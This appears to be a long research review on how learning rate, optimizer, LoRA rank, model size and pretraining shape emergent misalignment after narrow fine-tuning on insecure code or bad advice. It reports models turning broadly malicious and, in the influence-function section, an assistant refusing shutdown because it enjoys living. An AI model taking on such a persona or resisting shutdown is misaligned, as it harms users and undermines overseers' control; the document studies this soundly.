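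The two models had nearly equal coding skill but may have differed in loss, because a model that already writes insecure code almost every time can still lower its loss by becoming more certain of the exact tokens. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the low rate to slow training enough to avoid a late phase in which misalignment develops. If it works that way, the low rate substitutes for early stopping. It would still be useful to a developer without access to checkpoints, though the result comes from a single reduced rate.

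A low learning rate would be more useful if it helped where early stopping fails. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested their open models on TruthfulQA after training on insecure code, and 13 combinations of model and seed became less truthful. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint had learned 99% of the task on average without a significant loss of truthfulness. Early stopping failed in the other two, where truthfulness fell when one model had learned only 5.9% of the task and the other none of it. The researchers suggest that a lower rate might let such models find a narrower solution, but they didn't test this.

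The learning rate and the number of steps must also be considered together, because a low rate over a long run can move the weights as far as a high rate over a short one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu accounted for this when they extended their feature-blocking experiments beyond one epoch. Their single-epoch runs used a rate that fell steadily from 0.000075 to zero. For the longer runs they used a constant 0.0000375, the average of the original schedule, so that the first epoch would move the weights about as far as before. By the time misalignment returned in the longer runs, the weights had moved much further than in the single-epoch runs.

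### Settings that don't carry over to another dataset

Developers often reuse learning rates that worked for a similar model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works for preference training. The researchers used DPO to train five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and $\beta$, which controls how close the model stays to the reference model. They scored the trained models on four chat tests, judged by another language model, and seven fixed tests of abilities such as math and following instructions.

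For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination of settings would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons against the worst. The worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO.

The researchers then repeated nine combinations on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback. They scored how well the best settings from the first dataset did on UltraFeedback, from 0 (the best of the nine) to 1 (the worst).

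| Model size | Cost of reusing the settings |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best settings on one dataset were the worst of the nine on the other. The best learning rate reversed between the datasets, and on UltraFeedback it was the highest tested, 0.000004.

The larger models may have needed a higher learning rate on UltraFeedback because the run was shorter, rather than because of the dataset's content. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one epoch took about 469 steps instead of 2,031. A rate of 0.000004 for 469 steps adds up to roughly the same total as 0.000001 for 2,031 steps, so the models' weights may have needed to move a similar amount on both datasets. Training for the same number of steps on each dataset would test this. Each combination was also trained only once,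 so chance may account for some of the differences.

The best learning rate also depended on the measure used. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on the chat tests at a rate of 0.0000004 and on the fixed tests at a rate five times as high. Loss on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of performance on either kind of test. The settings with the lowest loss had an overall score about halfway between the best and the worst.

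Loss and misalignment were closely linked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments because what models learned from the harmful datasets was much the same as what the tests measured, so a model that learned more of the data did worse. From general preference data, by contrast, models learn many things at once, and only some of them improve a given score. Equal loss is therefore useful for checking that two models have learned about the same amount, but the lowest loss doesn't identify the better model. Comparing losses in DPO also requires the same $\beta$, because changing $\beta$ changes the loss itself.

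Mahadik and colleagues didn't test whether the models' preferences followed intended or incidental features, or how broadly those preferences generalized, so their results apply to values only by analogy. Still, if a new dataset can reverse which learning rate works best for something as well studied as chat quality, a developer shouldn't assume that a rate that kept one preference narrow will keep another narrow.

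Short trial runs can help choose settings with less compute. After about 30% of training on the first dataset, the ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Short trials may work less well for emergent misalignment, though. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, several models showed no significant misalignment until more than halfway through training, so a trial that ended at 30% would have missed it.

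## Optimizer choice and the size of the trained adapter

Unlike the learning rate, the optimizer can change the relative sizes of the weight updates, so two optimizers can strengthen different features from the same gradient. The rank of a LoRA adapter constrains training in a different way.

### How SGD, Adam and Muon use a gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves a weight matrix $W$ directly against the gradient $G$, with learning rate $\eta$:

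$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t$$

A weight whose gradient is ten times as large moves ten times as far.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for recent gradients and $v$ for their squares:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$ separately for each weight. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves the same distance, and the gradient determines only the direction.

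Muon is a newer optimizer, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. It works on the whole matrix at once. It adds momentum to the gradient and splits the result into patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. In the notation $G = USV^{\top}$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ hold the patterns and $S$ holds their strengths. Muon then sets every nonzero strength to 1, using a fast approximation:

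$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_t V_t^{\top}$$

For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has this gradient:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

It combines a pattern of strength 4, in which the two inputs rise together, with a pattern of strength 2, in which one rises as the other falls. The table shows how far each optimizer's first update moves the weights along each pattern, before multiplication by the learning rate.

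| Optimizer | Stronger pattern | Weaker pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 |

Adam's first update leaves out the weaker pattern here because all four gradients have the same sign, so all four weights move by the same amount. If the gradient had 4 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each pattern would have its own weight, and Adam would move both equally, as Muon does. Adam therefore evens out the updates to features that depend on different weights, while Muon also does this when features share weights.

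*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains how the optimizer affects the order of learning in a two-layer network without nonlinear units. When the weights start out tiny, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength $s$ takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$. With a simplified Muon without momentum, the network learns all the patterns together, and after time $t$ it has learned each one to a strength of $\min(t^2, s)$.

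With strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes about four times as long to learn the weaker pattern as the stronger one, so it passes through a stage when the network uses only the strongest feature. Simplified Muon has no such stage. It has learned one unit of each pattern at $t = 1$, which completes the weaker one, and it completes the stronger one at $t = 2$.

### A colored patch and a bright pixel

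*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks rely less on an incidental feature when trained with Adam instead of SGD. The researchers added a small colored patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. They trained a two-layer network with each optimizer to tell the zeros from the other digits, then swapped the colors at test time. The network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and the one trained with Adam scored 86%.

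A network that used only the patch would have misclassified every test image, so both networks must have used the digits to some extent. The SGD network agreed with a purely linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that SGD had found a simpler rule. The training set contained no separating examples, so Adam's advantage can't come from the process that Barsbey and colleagues propose for large learning rates, which requires some such examples.

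Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that, on artificial data with two informative inputs, gradient descent leads a two-layer network to use only one input and draw a straight boundary between the classes. They proved that a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, leads the network to use both inputs and draw a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. In one experiment on such data, ordinary Adam gave a test accuracy only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent.

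Adam also did better than SGD on a version of the digit-and-vehicle pictures in which the vehicle always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was still low, at 14.2% for Adam and 0.8% for SGD. When the researchers retrained only the final layer on balanced data, it rose to 84.7% for Adam and 71.0% for SGD. The Adam network had therefore learned more about the vehicles, but its original final layer made little use of that information. Adam's worst-group accuracy was also higher on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features aren't always better.

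Dragutinović and colleagues found a case where SGD did better. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a location that revealed the digit. They then tested small image networks on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the location for a different digit.

At the pixel's normal brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit for much longer during training than the Muon network. At the end of training, when the two features disagreed, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel. A linear readout could recover both features from either network, so both networks had learned both features, but the optimizer had changed which one dominated the answer.

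The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright. The same was true when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. In those experiments, Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint.

The order in which the features are learned explains this reversal. If the digit is the stronger feature, SGD learns it first and the pixel adds little. If the pixel is stronger, SGD learns it first, while Muon learns both together. The colored patch may have been a similarly strong feature, which would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has compared its strength with the pixel's.

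The brightness comparison also used each network's peak accuracy during training, and a developer who didn't know about the pixel would have no way to tell when that peak occurred.

These results support only the conclusion that the ranking of optimizers depends on the data. To apply it to a chat model, one would need to know whether, for example, accuracy or length is the stronger feature in the preference data. The experiments also used small networks or standard classification datasets, and none trained a model's values.

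### One shared rule or several separate ones

The optimizer may also affect how broadly a learned rule generalizes. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on steps of −2. A model that has learned one general rule for stepping around the circle should be able to predict these sequences too. The model trained with SGD predicted them nearly as well as sequences with steps of 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD model relied mainly on one attention head (a component that combines information across tokens), while the Muon model spread its solution across two.

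If the same thing happened with preferences, a model trained with Muon might learn honesty in medicine and honesty in law as separate habits. But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers added feed-forward layers or layer normalization, or switched to the cross-entropy loss, all of which are standard in language models. Adam and AdamW also failed on the steps of −2. Developers rarely train large language models with SGD, which is unstable at that scale, so they usually choose between optimizers that failed this test.

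### How rank limits an update

Muon spreads each update evenly over many directions, whereas LoRA restricts the total change to a few. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ changes a weight matrix from $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$. For an input $x$, the adapter changes the layer's output by

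$$\alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$$

A rank-1 adapter computes one number from the input and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has only 8,192 trainable parameters.

A low rank doesn't necessarily make a behavior broad. If the detector $a$ responded only to medical questions, the adapter would change only the answers to those questions. But training may not find a detector that precise, and a higher rank gives it more detectors and output directions to combine. Changing the rank can also change the scaling, so a comparison between ranks may not isolate the effect of the number of directions.

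### Misalignment from insecure code at different ranks

*Open problems in emergent misalignment* notes that all the open models in the original work used LoRA, and it lists rank and full fine-tuning as settings to test. Many people suspected that LoRA caused the misalignment.

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) of FAR.AI hypothesizes that a small adapter can't easily build new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies an existing malicious persona that would write such code. Cundy compares this to method acting. A very small adapter should learn too little to have much effect, while a very large one should be able to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate ranks.

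Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, but misalignment on unrelated questions peaked near rank 50 and then declined. Above that peak, lower loss came with less misalignment, whereas Zhang and colleagues usually found the opposite when they compared training runs.

The evidence is weak, however, and Cundy lists several reasons for caution:

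- The misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about granting a wish and one about making money quickly.
- Other questions showed different patterns, and some misalignment remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little.
- Models that fit the data better more often answered ordinary questions with code. The judge tended to score such answers as incoherent, and the misalignment rate excluded incoherent answers.

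The last problem could produce a decline at high ranks even if the models were no less malicious. Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, and did not have enough memory for full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, included full fine-tuning. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and counted answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

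| Training method | Share of all answers | Share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | not listed |

A shift toward answering in code can't explain the whole decline, because misalignment also fell among the prose answers. With full fine-tuning, the misalignment rate stayed near zero across four seeds and several combinations of learning rate and training length. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since the paper reports rates from 3.4% to 5.1% for rank 32 alone. The gap between ranks 1 and 64 is much larger than that range.

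The two sweeps gave conflicting results at low ranks. Misalignment rose between rank 2 and about rank 50 in Cundy's experiment, but was highest at rank 1 in Drake and Eberstadt's. The models, prompt formats and judges all differed, so the cause is unclear. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their sweep on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. Even within one model family, training on insecure code at a low rank caused much misalignment only in the largest model tested.

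### Rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning

Other results show that even the smallest possible adapter can cause broad misalignment. In a 2025 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, researchers attached one rank-1 adapter to one of the model's 48 layers and raised its learning rate and scaling factor. The model then gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on bad sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after bad financial advice. More than 99.5% of answers were coherent. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced the misalignment caused by insecure code in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by training an adapter on a single layer.

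Full fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment. The 2025 experiment also included full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, after which up to 36% of the model's answers were misaligned after one epoch. Kaczer (2025) reported emergent misalignment from both rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, 22.1% of the 32-billion-parameter chat model's answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice.

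Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and found misalignment with both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They also changed the learning rate and the scaling factor between the two setups, so their results don't show which setup causes more misalignment.

Their experiments also show that superficial properties of the data, such as answer length, can easily mislead researchers. About 40 examples of safe financial advice at first seemed to realign the model and protect it against further training on bad advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, training on bad advice misaligned the model again.

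### Does limited capacity force a broad change?

The strong form of the hypothesis is that models become broadly misaligned because an adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow task separately. The results from full fine-tuning refute this. Training all the weights removes the limit on rank, yet bad medical advice still caused broad misalignment. This may be because the general solution is more efficient than the narrow one, as Soligo and colleagues found, so training could favor it even when the model has ample capacity for either.

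A weaker version is still plausible, in which a low rank makes an existing persona more useful for fitting some datasets. To look for this effect, Drake and Eberstadt computed a "misaligned" direction from the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then measured how the loss on insecure code changed as they moved activations along that direction.

Before fine-tuning, moving the model along the misalignment direction lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, so the direction no longer helped the model fit the data, as we would expect if full fine-tuning had built a separate way to write insecure code. But the slope for secure code before fine-tuning was −0.37, so most of the direction's initial benefit was apparently not specific to insecure code.

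The direction in which fine-tuning moved the activations gives similarly mixed support. Training on insecure code moved them somewhat toward misalignment at rank 1 (cosine similarity 0.17), less so at rank 64 (0.05), and away from it with full fine-tuning (−0.10). However, full fine-tuning on secure code also moved them away from misalignment by about the same amount on average, so the negative value seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on code, not a sign that the model had specifically avoided a malicious solution.

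Another experiment separated the rank of an update from its size. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the model on insecure code with a penalty on the squared distance between the new and original weights. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength. If any limit on the update could force a broad change, misalignment should have risen substantially. But the strongest penalty also eliminated the insecure coding, so that run provides little evidence about how a model learns the task under a tight limit.

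Drake and Eberstadt propose that the outcome depends on capacity and on the distance between the training task and broad misalignment. Bad medical advice is close to broad misalignment, so fitting it spreads the behavior under any method. Insecure code is further away, so fitting it spreads the behavior only when a low rank makes a separate solution hard to learn. This explanation fits their results, but they devised it after seeing most of those results, and their direct measure of distance separated the datasets only weakly.

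GPT-4o is a difficult case for this explanation. Drake and Eberstadt cite Wang and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. They suggest that insecure code may be closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they couldn't measure this. Unless researchers can measure how close the two are before training, the explanation can fit almost any difference between models.

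A higher rank may be worth testing when narrow training data causes broad changes, but it isn't a dependable safeguard. As with learning rates, the test should compare checkpoints with equal training loss. It should also use the model intended for release, because models can respond differently at the same rank. Schreiber and Goldstein fixed the rank at 32 and found that insecure code caused misalignment with both random seeds in only two of their 12 open models.

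## Model size and pretraining

The two open models that became misaligned with both random seeds after fine-tuning on insecure code each have more than 200 billion parameters, so size may affect how broadly a preference generalizes. But larger models usually also train on more text and do better on tests of ability, which could matter too. Extra parameters make it easier to memorize exceptions, extra pretraining changes which features a model tends to use, and a more capable model may pick up subtler patterns in its fine-tuning data. A small chat model and a large one usually differ in parameters, pretraining and capability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

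### Larger networks and memorized exceptions

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the work on group DRO, provides the main evidence that extra parameters can increase reliance on an incidental feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, weighting the loss so that each group counted equally, which is a simpler form of training for the worst-off group.

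On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a lower average error but misclassified more than 60% of images in their worst group. On Waterbirds, a simple classifier took random combinations of a pretrained network's features as input. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% with enough to fit every training image.

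A small network that relies on the background gets the exceptions wrong, and the weighting increases how much those mistakes add to the loss. A large network can rely on the background and memorize the exceptions. It could also rely on the bird and memorize any hard cases, but the researchers propose that it uses the background because training favors the solution that requires less memorization.

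In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the accurate answer is the longer one in 980. Suppose a network can measure length perfectly but judges accuracy correctly in only 95% of the pairs. Following length requires less memorization, because it leaves 20 pairs to memorize, compared with 50 for accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with one intended feature, one incidental feature and many noise inputs, which the model can use to memorize individual examples. When such a model can fit all the data, training leads to the solution with the smallest weights. A solution $w$ that ignores the intended feature can satisfy

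$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{\text{exceptions}}}{\sigma^2}$$

while any solution that ignores the incidental feature has

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise inputs, and the $c$ terms are constants. The first bound grows only with the number of exceptions, while the second grows with the size of the whole dataset, because the intended feature is noisy and predicts the wrong label for a fixed share of all examples. If exceptions are rare enough, the model that uses the incidental feature has smaller weights. The researchers prove that its worst-group error can then be at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. Under similar conditions, but without noise inputs that the model can use to memorize examples, the worst-group error is below a quarter.

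The argument assumes that the intended feature is harder for the network to detect than the incidental one. If the network could judge accuracy perfectly, it could follow accuracy without memorization. In experiments on artificial data, increasing model size was harmful only when the incidental feature was at least as clear as the intended one. Increasing size became helpful when exceptions made up half of the data.

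The theory also suggests an unusual remedy, discarding most of the ordinary examples. If the trainers keep the 20 exceptions and only 20 of the other comparisons, a model that follows length must still memorize 20 pairs, but one that follows accuracy now has to memorize only about two. On CelebA, the researchers kept 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images, and its average error was about the same. On the reduced dataset, larger networks did better on the worst group.

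Giving exceptions more weight doesn't have this effect on a large network. In the linear theory, a model that can fit every example reaches the same solution however the examples are weighted. Discarding data changes how much the model has to memorize, but trainers have to know which examples are the exceptions.

### Size under ordinary training

Most developers minimize the average loss without weighting any groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested model size under this kind of training. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, starting some from pretrained weights and others from random ones. In all of these comparisons, larger networks performed at least as well as smaller ones on the worst-performing group.

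This is consistent with the 2020 result. Sagawa and colleagues also found that networks of every size did badly on the worst group when they minimized the average loss. Extra size did harm by removing the benefit that weighting gave small networks, so it had this effect only when weighting was used.

Pham and colleagues also separated the effect of size from that of pretraining. Among networks that started from random weights, size made little difference. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, though not on CelebA. Going from an 18-layer pretrained network to a 152-layer one cut the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%.

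One possible reason, based on the memorization account, is that a larger pretrained network may represent the bird itself more clearly, so following the bird would leave fewer hard cases to memorize. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, more parameters help when pretraining has used them to make the intended feature easier to read from the network's representations.

A large model's better average score is still weak evidence that it uses the intended feature. Bombari and Mondelli extend their analysis of penalized linear models to overparameterized nonlinear ones. They show that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data where the correlation holds.

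### How much text a model needs before it prefers the deeper feature

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining directly. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base model, which had trained on about 30 billion.

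They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In each of 20 tasks, the labels matched both a linguistic feature and a surface feature. For example, every sentence in one class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the". The researchers tested the models on sentences where the two features disagreed, using sentence patterns that hadn't appeared in training.

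Most models could learn each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label, even with little pretraining. Of the four linguistic features, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, only two were difficult for models pretrained on less than 100 million words. Yet when a linguistic feature and a surface feature both fit the labels, the models with less pretraining usually followed the surface feature, even though they were able to use the linguistic one.

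Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features when the training data contained no separating examples, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. In further runs, separating examples replaced up to 1% of the training sentences.

| Pretraining text | Separating examples needed before the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1% |
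| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Close to none |

Pretraining and separating examples can partly substitute for each other. In one task, the label could be predicted from either an irregular past-tense verb or title-style capitalization. RoBERTa-base needed 10 separating examples out of 10,000 to follow the verb reliably, while models pretrained on only 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

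The models' preferences among surface features were also hard to predict. They had little preference for sentence length, even when no training examples separated it from the competing feature, but they strongly preferred capitalization. A chat model may still pick up on length in preference data, where "longer" is a comparison between two answers and often accompanies other signs of quality.

Parameter count may explain part of the trend. The researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller collections of text, to avoid overfitting, and RoBERTa-base was the largest model in the study. It was also trained on more kinds of text. The features were grammatical, so the result applies to values only by analogy. It does suggest that even if a model represents honesty internally, fine-tuning won't necessarily make the model rely on it.

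### What influences a larger model's answers

A 2023 study approached generalization from the other direction, by asking which pretraining passages contributed to a given answer. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how adding a passage $z$ to the training data would change some measurable output $f$, such as the probability of the answer:

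$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The first term measures how the output depends on the weights $\theta$, and the last is the gradient of the loss on the passage. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each change in the weights would affect the model's predictions on its training data, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. A passage has a large positive influence if learning it would move the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

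In one example, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared strings of words with that answer but had little or no connection to its meaning. One concerned a government that had no right to "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages had few words in common with the answer but shared its theme of wanting to survive.

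Grosse and colleagues found the same shift toward abstraction in mathematics, programming and text in different languages. If fine-tuning works similarly, a preference taught to a large model, whether good or bad, should spread to situations that share a theme with the training data, while a small model's preference should depend more on shared wording.

That inference goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers analyzed only pretraining, some of each model's layers, and a fraction of the text. Abstraction had clear limits even in the largest models, where a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer. The method is also in doubt. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because a change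 in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior.

### Emergent misalignment in small and large models

Fine-tuning models of different sizes on the same narrow data is a more direct test of how broadly learned preferences generalize. The first results suggested that size has a strong effect. Kaczér and colleagues recount that emergent misalignment was most robust in GPT-4o and much less evident in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

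In 2025, researchers fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All nine models, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters, became misaligned on every dataset. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and 95% of its answers were coherent. Misalignment rose only weakly with size, and the Gemma models were harder to misalign than the others. The choice of dataset made a large difference at a fixed size. Qwen models with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time after training on the advice, compared with 6% for the coding version of the model after training on insecure code.

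In 2026, Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger relation with size. They measured how much lower a model scored on a ten-point alignment scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Across GPT-4o and 12 open models, this gap correlated with parameter count at 0.67. After training on reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and loss of alignment was 0.90. The table shows the gap after training on code for most of the open models.

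| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 |
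| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

The largest models show the largest gaps, but models of equal size also differ a great deal. The average gap for DeepSeek-V3.1 was twice that of its base version, which has the same number of parameters but hasn't had the later training that makes a chat model. Among the models with 70 billion parameters, however, the base model had the larger gap. The gap therefore depends on a model's training history as well as its size.

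Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that a few of the largest models could be responsible for the whole correlation, and that size is confounded with model family. They had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. They cite a 2025 study that found the opposite tendency in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though it wasn't statistically significant. They suggest there may be a threshold above that range rather than a steady rise.

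*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) provides a more controlled result from another kind of training. It tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In self-distillation, a model trains to reproduce the outputs it gives when its prompt contains extra information. Here the extra information was a fixed cue, the word "Excellent", and the prompts were harmful requests. The larger the model, the more its misalignment had increased after repeated rounds.

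The paper attributes this to capability. Larger models respond more strongly to information in their prompts, so the cue shifts their outputs further and gives the training a stronger signal. Part of the trend may also arise because the smaller models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, which left less room for an increase. The change in the smallest model was negative. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, which isn't the same as malice spreading from narrow data to unrelated questions.

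### Why comparisons between sizes can mislead

A model's apparent susceptibility can depend more on the dataset than on the model. Earlier work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found misalignment of about 42% in Qwen3-32B after training on medical data, compared with 0% to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version, but found none in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. A researcher who had only the code result might conclude that a model with 32 billion parameters is too small to become misaligned from such training.

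The measured effect also depends on the test questions. GPT-4o's 20% rate came from the original eight questions, and the rate was 6% on 48 preregistered questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, training on insecure code lowered its score on a deception test by 23.1 percentage points more than training on secure code did. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the difference was only about one point. If two papers test different models with different questions, the questions alone could explain a gap this large.

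Nearly all these scores come from a language model acting as judge, and judges disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 completions, with agreement of 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Disagreement matters less when one judge scores every model. Zhang and colleagues used three judges to save money but never mixed them within a paired comparison.

Training loss is harder to control. A larger model often fits the same data more closely in the same number of steps, and Zhang and colleagues usually found more misalignment at lower loss. They point out that many claims about which datasets cause more misalignment overlook simple settings such as the learning rate, a problem that also affects claims about size. Schreiber and Goldstein set a separate learning rate for each model by a rule of thumb and trained every model for one pass through the data.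 Their correlation could therefore arise because larger models generalize more broadly, because they learn the task more thoroughly, or both.

Small models may already answer badly before fine-tuning, or may lose ability during it. A raw misalignment rate does not distinguish either problem from misalignment. Domingues and colleagues help to avoid this confusion by using matched controls and scoring ability separately. A cleaner test of size would apply these controls to several models from one family and compare checkpoints with equal loss, using the same judge and several seeds.

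### The order and balance of pretraining data

Two models with the same size and training data can respond differently to fine-tuning if they were trained on that data in a different order. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) showed this in very small transformers. Each input contained four strings of symbols, each followed by either its first symbol or its last. The model had to infer from these examples which of the two symbols to give for a fifth string.

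In balanced training, each rule applied to half of the inputs throughout. In imbalanced training, one rule started with 90% of the inputs and its share gradually fell to 50%. All 100 models with imbalanced training learned to apply both rules to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 models with balanced training did. Most of the other 78 memorized the training set.

The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and keep doing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Models from imbalanced training rarely refused the task they were supposed to keep doing, but models from balanced training often refused it early in fine-tuning, and their accuracy on it fell before recovering.

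To see why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, which removes information about the particular input. After balanced training, accuracy fell to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other, so both depended on that layer. After imbalanced training, accuracy fell to 2.1% on one task and stayed at 99.1% on the other. When two behaviors use separate parts of a network, fine-tuning can change one with less effect on the other. The researchers suggest measuring the similarity of two tasks' internal representations as an early warning that fine-tuning on one will affect the other.

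All five models tested also learned both rules, though more slowly, when trained on a fixed 85:15 mixture instead of gradually changing proportions. The fixed mixture also reduced mistaken refusals. The gradual change therefore wasn't essential, and the important factor may be that the model learns one task before the other.

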